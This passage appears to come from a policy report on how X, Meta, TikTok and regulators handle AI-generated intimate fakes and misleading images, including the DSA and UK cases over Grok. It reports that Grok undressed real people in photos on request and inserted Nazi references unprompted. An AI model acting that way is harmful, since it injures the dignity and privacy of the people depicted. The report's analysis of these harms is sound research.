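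Without such signals, the platform has to judge from the image itself, and this is getting harder. RINE's falling detection rate is typical of the six detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of AI images caught by BFree, another specialised detector, fell from 71% to 42%. General-purpose models declined less, with Google's Gemma 3 falling from 82% to 62% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 61% to 46%. The rate of false alarms hardly changed, so detection fell because newer fakes look more like photographs.

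False alarms are a serious problem when a rule reduces people's reach. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the six, caught 55% of AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of genuine ones. On a feed where 100 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, it would flag 55 of those and about 135 real photographs, so roughly seven in ten of the people notified would have done nothing wrong. Meta hasn't said how well its own detection performs. It could avoid most of these mistakes by acting only on watermarks and metadata, but it would then miss any picture that had lost them.

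### Labels

A label leaves a post in place and gives viewers information. Experiments suggest that this changes what people believe more than what they do.

Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. According to LeeYouk's review, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post. Warnings about harm, with or without a mention of AI, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Another experiment in the review found that a label's design affected how much people trusted the label, but that having a label did not significantly change the engagement people reported. These are mostly survey answers, and people may behave differently in a real feed.

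Labels can also mislead. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But it also made participants more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants apparently took the label to mean that the claim was false, when it only describes the image. This is a serious drawback on X, where most misleading images are real photographs.

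Facebook users rarely open the explanation behind an AI label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that they saw the "AI info" label more than 380 billion times in 29 days of October 2024 and clicked on it or otherwise acted on it about 26 million times, or about once every 15,000 views. Many may have read and understood the label without clicking on it.

Labels are nearly useless against fake nudes. The victim suffers whether or not viewers know the picture is fake, and some viewers want it because it is fake.

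#### Why creators hide their use of AI

Labels also depend on creators, who may have reasons not to add them. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Suppose a label reduces a post's views by 10% and the platform detects one unlabelled AI post in three. A creator then gets more views on average by hiding the AI, unless detection reduces the post's views by more than 30%. Losing recommendations on Instagram could well reduce views by more than that, especially for accounts with few followers, so Meta's penalty may be large enough to deter hiding. The experiments suggest that a label reduces engagement only slightly for most creators, which gives them even less reason to hide the AI. Labels do the most damage to creators whose posts work only if viewers believe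 them, and these are the people a labelling rule most needs to catch. If they add the label when Meta detects the post, it becomes eligible for recommendation again, but by then it may have had most of its views.

Platforms may not keep enforcing disclosure rules, according to an economic model by Wu and colleagues. In the model, a disclosure rule raises the platform's profit only while AI-generated content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. As AI improves, the most profitable policy moves from strict enforcement to partial screening and finally to no enforcement. The rule also leaves creators as a group worse off. The model covers only what is best for the platform's revenue and leaves out harms such as injury to a person shown in a fake. A regulator might therefore want labels long after they stop being profitable for the platform.

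### User reports and removal

Removal depends on someone noticing a harmful post, reporting it and getting a response. Qiwei and colleagues tested the last step on X in 2024. They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist and used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts posted each picture once, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers then waited at least ten days, partly to see whether X would remove the pictures unprompted.

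Researchers reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, with the message "This is a photo of me. I do not consent to it being posted." They reported another 25 as copyright infringement, saying that the reporter owned the photo and did not consent to its publication. X removed all the posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, and in about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the posts reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks.

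The difference is far too large to be chance, although X seems to have handled all the copyright reports about one woman together, so the 25 removals were not fully independent decisions. The posts were also unusual because they had almost no viewers and carried pornography hashtags on a platform that allows consensual nudity. X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading widely or had drawn press attention. Still, the audit shows that X could remove a picture within a day when it chose to. Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to federal copyright law, which required X to respond to a valid notice, whereas its nudity policy was voluntary.

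Copyright is still a poor remedy for victims. It works only for people who own the rights to the photo, usually because they took it. X passes the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, which could put a victim in danger. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines these limits in more detail and argues that the copyright system does not serve victims well.

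In a preliminary test for the audit, X also removed only the post the researchers reported, even when the same account had posted the identical picture twice. A victim would have to find and report every copy.

Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate fakes within 48 hours of a valid report. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms that week that found some way to report such images on all except Apple's. X had added an option to its app that names the law. Some routes were hard to find, and Bluesky appeared to require an account, which a victim may not have. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites people to complain to the agency if a platform hasn't acted after 48 hours.

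A reporting form does not guarantee a response, as a 2024 audit of X's nudity form showed. Techdirt (2026) called on platforms to publish how their removal systems are working. Repeating the audit under the new law would be a more independent test than the platforms' own reports.

#### How long corrections take

Even quick removal comes after much of the damage. Qiwei and colleagues cite research that online posts peak within about 30 hours, so a picture that X removes after 20 hours may already have reached most of the people who would have seen it there.

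Community Notes are no faster. In the posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, the median time to a first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos. Those times measure when someone wrote a note, but X doesn't show a note until enough raters with different political views agree that it is helpful. Raters reached agreement on a note for only 31% of AI image posts and 36% of AI video posts, and they judged some of those notes unhelpful. The data also omit posts on which nobody wrote a note.

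Notes change behaviour when people see them in time. Chrysidis and colleagues cite an early trial in which people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. A study done after X launched the system everywhere found no significant drop in engagement, probably because most notes arrived too late.

### Early or late

Fakes made with X's generator and fakes uploaded from elsewhere call for different controls, and the right balance depends on how many there are of each. Suppose a platform would carry 1,000 intimate fakes, each with 100 views. An early control blocks 90% of the fakes that the platform's own generator would make. A late control removes half of all fakes, but only after each has had half its views.

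| | Fakes that exist | Views |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Early control, 700 from the platform's own generator | 370 | 37,000 |
| Early control, 100 from the platform's own generator | 910 | 91,000 |
| Late control, either case | 1,000 | 75,000 |

The early control is far better when most of the fakes come from the platform's own tool. When most come from elsewhere, the late control prevents more views, but it doesn't stop anyone from making a fake. Nobody has measured what share of the fakes on X come from Grok. That share was presumably very high during the January 2026 surge, so refusals would have prevented many of them.

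The type of harm matters as much as the source. An intimate fake can injure someone as soon as it exists, and the operator can often judge it from the source photo, the request and the result. Whether a news picture deceives anyone depends on its caption, which someone else may add later. Only about 16% of the misleading image posts in Chrysidis and colleagues' data were AI-generated, so even perfect filters on every AI generator would have left the other 84%. To limit deception, a platform needs controls that work on any post, whether or not the image is AI-generated.

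Early controls also depend on the operator's willingness to use them, as X's slow response to the surge showed. Late controls give outsiders some influence, because a victim can report a post and a volunteer can write a note. But the operator decides whether to act on the report, as Qiwei and colleagues found, unless the law requires it to act.

### The free-speech objection

Minnesota tried to require refusals by law. A law that took effect on 1 August 2026 bars website operators and software developers from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The penalty is $500,000 per violation.

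xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much of it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The US Justice Department has backed the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. So has a less likely ally, Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, who thinks people should shun nudifying tools and their users but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad".

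The objection has some force. A ban on making an image applies before publication, even to pictures that nobody else would ever see. Heavy penalties would also push a cautious company to block a great deal of lawful material, because letting through one forbidden picture a day would risk penalties of $500,000 a day.

Critics make a similar complaint about compulsory removal. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the 48-hour rule encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never", because they face large fines for leaving a picture up but have immunity if they wrongly remove one in good faith. She fears that people will use false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish consensual material, and political speech that the government dislikes.

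Minnesota replies that its law is narrowly tailored to the spread of non-consensual sexual images (Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban*, 2026). In September, a federal judge refused to block the law. He found that the balance of interests weighed heavily in favour of the state, which has an interest in protecting the public from the harm these images cause (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He ruled mainly on the grounds that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that the law would do it irreparable harm, so the decision did little to settle the constitutional question. On 2 October, an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues.

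The objection is much weaker against an operator acting voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts governments and doesn't oblige X to make a picture for anyone. A user whom Grok refuses can still criticise, describe or draw the person. A check limited to sexualised pictures of real people would affect very little political speech. Satirical or misleading pictures of politicians are harder to judge, so reversible controls, such as a label or a limit on recommendations with a right of appeal, are better than refusal.

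## What regulators assess as systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly lets platforms choose their own controls, whereas Minnesota's law bans a particular kind of image. The DSA requires the largest platforms to identify the risks their services create, reduce those risks, and document both steps for regulators. X's handling of Grok is an important test of how these requirements apply to a product that combines generation, posting and recommendation.

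### The duties in the DSA

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires only very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks. These are risks that come from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems", or from how people use it. The European Commission designates these platforms and search engines by the size of their EU audience, and its list includes X, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook.

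The article doesn't define systemic risk but lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content through the service
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, private life, data protection, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

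An intimate deepfake of a real woman can fall into three of the four categories, because it may be illegal, it injures her dignity and privacy, and it is a form of gender-based violence. For every category except illegal content, the list covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so a company can't wait for damage before assessing the risk. The list also includes free expression, so a filter that blocks a lot of lawful material creates a risk of its own.

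The article also requires companies to consider how their recommender systems and other algorithms, content moderation, terms of service and their enforcement, advertising systems and data practices influence these risks. They must do the same for the "amplification and potentially rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content. In the loop model, recommender design mostly affects v, the average audience of a public output. Moderation affects v and, where the operator also runs the generator, p, the share of harmful requests the generator fulfils. The article doesn't mention people copying what they see, but risks from the use of the service would include such copying.

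Article 34 does not require anyone to show that a coupled product does more harm than a separate generator would. X also has to assess fakes that people make elsewhere and upload, because these spread through its service too. The comparison matters more under Article 35, which requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures tailored to the specific risks. X can't tell whether tightening Grok's filter would be effective unless it knows how many of the fakes on X come from Grok.

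Article 35's examples of such measures include changing a service's features, speeding up moderation, testing and adapting the recommender, and marking realistic fakes that people could take for genuine. Lawmakers wrote the list before companies put chatbots into social networks, and it doesn't mention refusals by a generator. But it does include changes to a service's "design, features or functioning", which is broad enough to cover both refusals and returning Grok's pictures privately.

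#### Assessment before launch

Companies must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before deploying any functionality likely to have "a critical impact" on the risks they have identified. The second requirement may matter most for a coupled product. The surge on X lasted two weeks from Musk's posts to the announced block, so an annual review would have come either too early to catch it or months afterwards.

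Article 34 sets no threshold for how large an impact must be to count as critical, and the company makes the initial judgement. A company that expects little risk from a feature can therefore skip the assessment that might have changed that expectation. The Commission can check the decision later, since companies must keep the supporting documents for their assessments for at least three years and hand them over on request.

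#### Audits and penalties

Each platform must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a platform that rejects the auditor's recommendations must explain why.

If the Commission suspects a breach, it may issue preliminary findings. The company can then see the Commission's file and has at least 14 days to reply. In a final decision, the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

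A company that breaches the risk duties must also write an action plan and have another independent audit of how it carries the plan out. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, gives its opinion on the plan, and the Commission decides whether it is enough. This process may affect a product more than the fine does, because the Commission can keep rejecting measures that don't work.

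### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for risks from the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The European Commission's examples are models that could enable chemical or biological attacks or large cyberattacks, escape human control, or distort people's behaviour and beliefs. Regulators decide whether a model poses systemic risk mainly by its capabilities, though its reach in the EU market can also count.

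A systemic risk under the AI Act may not be one under the DSA, and vice versa. An image model of ordinary ability that digitally undresses people on request would probably pose no systemic risk under the AI Act, but a very large platform that let it post in public threads could create one under the DSA. A highly capable model that only a few laboratories can use might be a systemic risk under the AI Act even if it is never used on a social network.

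According to the text of Recital 118 of the AI Act in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, models and systems embedded in a very large platform fall under the risk-management rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Regulators should then presume that the platform has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless there are significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but doesn't create duties by itself.

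This avoids making a company assess the same risk twice. But the presumption depends on the quality of the DSA assessment, and a platform that leaves its generator out of that assessment could end up not assessing the generator under either law. The exception wouldn't help with intimate fakes, because the DSA already covers their spread. The Commission would have to enforce the DSA, as it is now trying to do with X.

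### The Commission's case against X

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding "Grok's functionalities" to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised". It is also investigating whether X sent it a separate risk assessment of the functionalities before launching them.

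That last point may be the easiest to decide, because it depends on whether X sent such a report and doesn't require an estimate of how many of the 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images showed people who hadn't consented. X could still argue that it had no reason to expect a critical impact. That would be hard to argue about the "Edit image" button of December 2025, because users had already got Grok to undress people in public replies earlier that year. It would be easier to argue about the launch of Grok's public replies in March 2025, when X had much less experience of what people would ask for.

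The parallel inquiry extends a case from December 2023 and concerns X's recommender systems, including the switch to a Grok-based ranker. Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* lists the relevant provisions as Articles 34 and 35 and a reporting duty in Article 42. The ranker selects posts rather than writing them, so it raises a different problem from the chatbot. X should be able to show how the new ranker changed what people see, for example by comparing the share of sexualised or hateful posts in the old and new feeds.

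Separate assessments of Grok and the ranker could miss how the two work together. In the hypothetical four-group experiment, 40 of the coupled product's 100 views appeared only when automatic posting and ranking were combined. Assessing Grok with ranking held fixed, and the ranker without Grok's pictures, would miss all 40. The Commission has both inquiries open and can ask for a joint assessment, although it didn't mention one in its announcement.

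#### Where the case stands

The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the investigation. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as open. That isn't unusually slow, since the Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and issued its preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland, the Commission has said it may impose interim measures on X before it reaches a decision, "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" to the service.

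X's public defence has mostly concerned what it did after the images spread. The law firm CMS writes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that X rejected the allegations and pointed to its new limits on explicit edits. Those limits support X's case that it mitigated the risks and could reduce a fine, but they aren't evidence that it assessed the risks before launch. They also didn't end the abuse, as Fontana and colleagues found Grok still fulfilling requests for intimate images in late March.

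#### US objections

In a separate case, the US government backed X's court challenge to a €120 million DSA fine in September 2026, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission had imposed the fine in December 2025 over X's paid check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. American officials denounced the fine as censorship and an attack on American companies.

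The censorship argument would be weakest in the Grok case, which includes possible child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle points out that such material is the most clearly illegal content, and argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law there, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The Commission has also fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the same law, which weakens the complaint that the EU singles out American companies.

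Political pressure could still delay the case or soften the outcome, but X has cooperated on at least some matters. In July, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules (MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026)).

### TikTok and the rabbit hole

The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, published on 6 November 2026, show more clearly how it reasons about feedback loops. They describe a loop between one user and the recommender. The more someone interacts with a kind of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends. If the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, the repetition can damage the person's mental health.

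Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as faulting TikTok's system for treating watching or liking a troubling video as a positive sign of interest. A teenager who keeps watching videos about extreme dieting because they upset her therefore gets more of them. Jiang and colleagues' simulated user drifted in a similar way, though real feeds have much less information about a person than the recommender in their worst case had.

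The harm from a TikTok rabbit hole comes from the sequence of videos. Every video may comply with TikTok's rules, so removing rule-breaking videos would not solve the problem. On X, by contrast, a single picture can do serious damage, and the copying loop produces more such pictures. A regulator who looked only at rabbit holes could miss the harm from copying.

#### What TikTok's own assessment covers

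*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the Commission's finding with TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok had identified the risk, which it calls "Concentrated Content", and acknowledged that repeated viewing may harm people even when each video is allowed. However, its method of measuring the risk was weak.

TikTok's report gives one set of ratings to a broad category called online engagement risks, which includes extended use and social comparison. It rates the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the risk remaining after TikTok's safeguards as medium. The report has little information about what users see after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme. Outsiders cannot work out how much the recommender contributes to the ratings.

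TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid showing similar videos on sensitive themes in a row. The report doesn't specify how much repetition the models allow. This matters because a feed could include thirty dieting videos in a hundred without ever showing two in a row.

TikTok supports its medium rating partly with figures on the videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion is meant for videos that don't break the rules, so the removal figures can't show whether it works. Isola also notes that the report measures user tools by how many people adopted them, not by whether they helped.

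A better test would count how many similar videos users were shown in the hour after watching one such video, with and without dispersion. TikTok can run that experiment on its own users, and the Commission has grounds under the DSA to ask why TikTok hasn't published one.

#### What the Commission wants changed

The November findings cover both the assessment and the safeguards, so TikTok would have to fix both. On Isola's reading, a platform must examine how its feed leads from a first video to a harmful sequence and whether its safeguards interrupt that sequence. Success would mean fewer and shorter harmful sequences.

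The Commission may also ask for changes to the product itself. In February 2026 it found, again provisionally, that infinite scroll and other features of TikTok were addictive, and suggested that TikTok change its app's design (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called those findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", and also disputes the November findings.

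The preliminary findings against Meta in December follow the same pattern. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says Meta didn't properly assess tactics that scammers use repeatedly, including AI-generated advertisements in which public figures seem to endorse investments. The risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission also relies on exposure, as millions of scam advertisements had produced billions of impressions. It suggests remedies such as verifying advertisers and making it easier to report many scams at once.

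If the Commission treated X in the same way, it would ask how X assessed a tactic it had already seen, in which users tagged Grok under a photo and asked it to show the person in fewer clothes. It could also ask how many people saw the results and how many of them then made similar requests. X should be able to answer both questions from its logs.

All of these findings are preliminary, and each company can contest them. They show which arguments the Commission thinks it can defend, but no court has yet reviewed those arguments.

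### What platforms write in their own reports

Risk assessments depend on companies to describe their own products, and Grok shows the weakness of this. The three annual X reports that Vergnolle examined never assessed Grok, though they discussed child sexual abuse material in general. One report called it a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls were managing the risk and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also found that X's reports on protecting minors mostly concern age checks and children's access to the platform, which would do little for a child whose photo someone else edits.

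According to documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If so, anyone properly assessing Grok would have had to report that a service with tens of millions of users had almost no one working to prevent major harms.

#### What counts as a related system

X's silence about Grok is defensible only if Grok is outside the service that X has to assess. The argument for excluding it is that Grok is also a separate product with its own app and website, so someone who makes a picture in the Grok app and shows it to nobody hasn't used X.

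Vergnolle answers that Grok comes in three variants and that treating it as one product hides its connection to X. She therefore counts Grok as either part of X's service or a related system. She wants the Commission to set clear limits so that platforms can't leave out integrated services when it suits them.

Her argument is strongest for the Grok account on X, which reads X's posts, publishes on X and appears in X's feeds. It would be hard to describe that account as anything other than part of the service. The standalone app is a closer call, because its only links to the platform's risks may be a shared company and a button for posting. But Article 34 also covers risks from the use of a service, so even if X won the argument about related systems, it would still have to assess how Grok's pictures spread on X, as it would for pictures from any other generator.

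#### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that X acknowledges in its newest report that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treats this mainly as a risk from content that people make elsewhere. X therefore overlooks the obvious generator, Grok, whose account posted millions of sexualised images over the preceding year. Vergnolle's count of three reports probably predates this one.

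Other platforms have begun to treat generative AI as a risk throughout their services, whereas in 2025 most described it as an emerging threat. Google added the risks of people using AI when they are thinking about suicide or self-harm and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress reported that generated text makes fake reviews harder to detect.

TikTok said it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to the end of March 2026, about 207,000 a day, with about 70% of the labelling done automatically. The figure doesn't show how much AI content TikTok carries, because nobody knows how many generated videos went unlabelled. A rise next year could mean more AI-generated videos or better detection.

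Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with a tool that matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use other terms. Their findings about what a report emphasises are therefore more reliable than a claim that it never mentions a subject.

*From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined the reports that platforms published in November 2025, concentrating on elections and public debate. It found that platforms still describe risk mainly as the work of "bad actors". X's statements about Grok also take this approach. A small group of repeat requesters did account for much of the abuse that Fontana and colleagues found, but a report that stops there leaves out the operator's own choices, such as whether Grok refuses, whether it replies in public and which users see the result in their feeds.

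Auditors provide some check on platforms, but a negative audit doesn't by itself change a product. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the site's reasons for not verifying every visitor's age and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

The Board publishes a yearly overview of the main systemic risks. The first included child sexual abuse material, dangerous products, and threats to minors and mental well-being, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. Under Article 35, the Board can also use sources other than the platforms' reports, including research based on platform data. X limited such research when it refused the Delft team's request for data on Grok.

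### How other rules treat a generator

Rules on intimate fakes differ mainly in whether they reach a generator that publishes nothing:

| Rule | Generator that returns pictures privately | Generator that posts on a large platform | Main duty on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Not covered, unless the service is itself designated as very large | Covered if it is part of the platform or a related system | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
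| EU ban on nudification systems | Covered | Covered | Prevent such images with adequate safeguards |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mostly not covered | Covered | Assess risks, prevent illegal images, remove them quickly |
| US Take It Down Act | No removal duty | Covered | Remove within 48 hours of a valid report |

#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to AI-generated images largely when generation is combined with posting. The regulator Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. It does cover them if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages, or if users can share them with other users of the service. Ofcom could therefore investigate the sharing of Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

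Ofcom may therefore be able to act on a picture if Grok posts it but not if Grok sends it privately. This fits a law about what people encounter online, but it gives operators a reason to move a troublesome tool into a separate app. British criminal law partly fills the gap, because since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create intimate images of people without their consent, or to request them, wherever the tool runs. However, that law applies to the person making the request, whom the police would have to find.

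Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that one issue is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, which is similar to the DSA's assessment before launch. Ofcom also tested X and Grok in February and March with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Those tests overlap with Fontana and colleagues' data, so Ofcom may have its own evidence of what Grok was still producing after the January restrictions.

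On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the child-protection duties without making findings on them (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography in certain circumstances, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has yet to decide whether it has grounds for a provisional finding that X broke the law, and it planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site.

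Ofcom is also demanding more from platforms in general. In September, it told companies they had only weeks left to introduce safeguards against illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

#### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

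The ban reaches further than dedicated nudification apps. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not offer a system intended for such images. Nor may it offer a general system that meets two conditions:

- Such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

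Grok would probably have met both conditions in early January 2026, since simple requests were enough to produce the images and it kept producing them for days after the press reported them. The ban didn't apply then, but the safeguards it now requires could include safe prompt design and abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

The ban covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of a person in sexually explicit activity, which leaves a gap for a product like Grok. Many of the edits that Fontana and colleagues confirmed put people in tighter, shorter or more suggestive clothes. Unless regulators interpret "intimate parts" broadly, the ban would not cover a picture of a stranger in a bikini, even if she found it humiliating. X would still have to consider such pictures under the DSA, which counts gender-based violence and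 harm to dignity among the risks.

Enforcement has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). After one day it is too soon to judge the law, but small operators who hide their identity will be much harder to fine than X.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad category that includes leftover search results and pages that put a nudifier link beside a politician's biography. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

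Shultz and colleagues argue that the DSA's strongest duties miss most of this harm because they apply only to the largest platforms, while the images are mainly on small and often offshore sites. The DSA's systemic-risk rules are therefore much better suited to a generator built into a large social network than to the separate tools it competes with. Shultz and colleagues want duties for the app stores, payment companies, hosts and search engines that those tools depend on.

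The EU has no fixed deadline for removing an intimate fake, whereas the US and the UK now require removal within 48 hours. Under the DSA, a company could be slow with one victim's report and still argue that its system as a whole reduces the risk. A deadline is more useful to that victim but gives the platform no reason to ask why so many people need to report pictures. The US Take It Down Act doesn't require an assessment before launch, as the DSA does, so a platform can add a public image generator without first examining what people will do with it.

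### Whether an operator's own bot counts as a user

Online services have long had legal protection for what their users post. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. X can rely on this protection when a person uploads a fake from a nudification site, but it is much less clear that X can do so when Grok makes the picture and posts it from Grok's own account.

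A model that undresses someone in a photo differs from photo-editing software that only changes pixels as the user directs, because the model invents the body under the clothes, which is the harmful part of the image. An operator could still argue that the generator is a neutral tool like that software, since the user supplied the photo, the idea and the request. This argument fits X's position that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content are no different from people who upload it.

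The wording of the law seems to favor the reply, because being responsible "in part" is enough. A court might still distinguish between a model that does exactly what a user asks and one that adds something harmful unprompted, as Grok did when it introduced Nazi references. The operator's responsibility is clearer in the Nazi case. The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon brought in November 2026 may lead to an answer, though they rely on consumer protection laws and could be decided by what the companies promised users.

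The EU's DSA similarly exempts a host from liability for illegal information that a user provided, if the host doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. Grok's posts fit this exemption badly too, because the company's own system writes them. But the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 don't depend on who would be liable for a particular picture. Neither does the US rule that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent.

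Whether Grok's posts count as user content or as X's own matters most for what an operator does before publication. If they count as user content, X can wait for complaints with little legal risk. If they count as X's own, X could be sued over any unlawful picture as soon as it appears, so it has much more reason to check pictures first. Returning pictures privately would also make the operator's legal position on any published copy more like that of an ordinary host.
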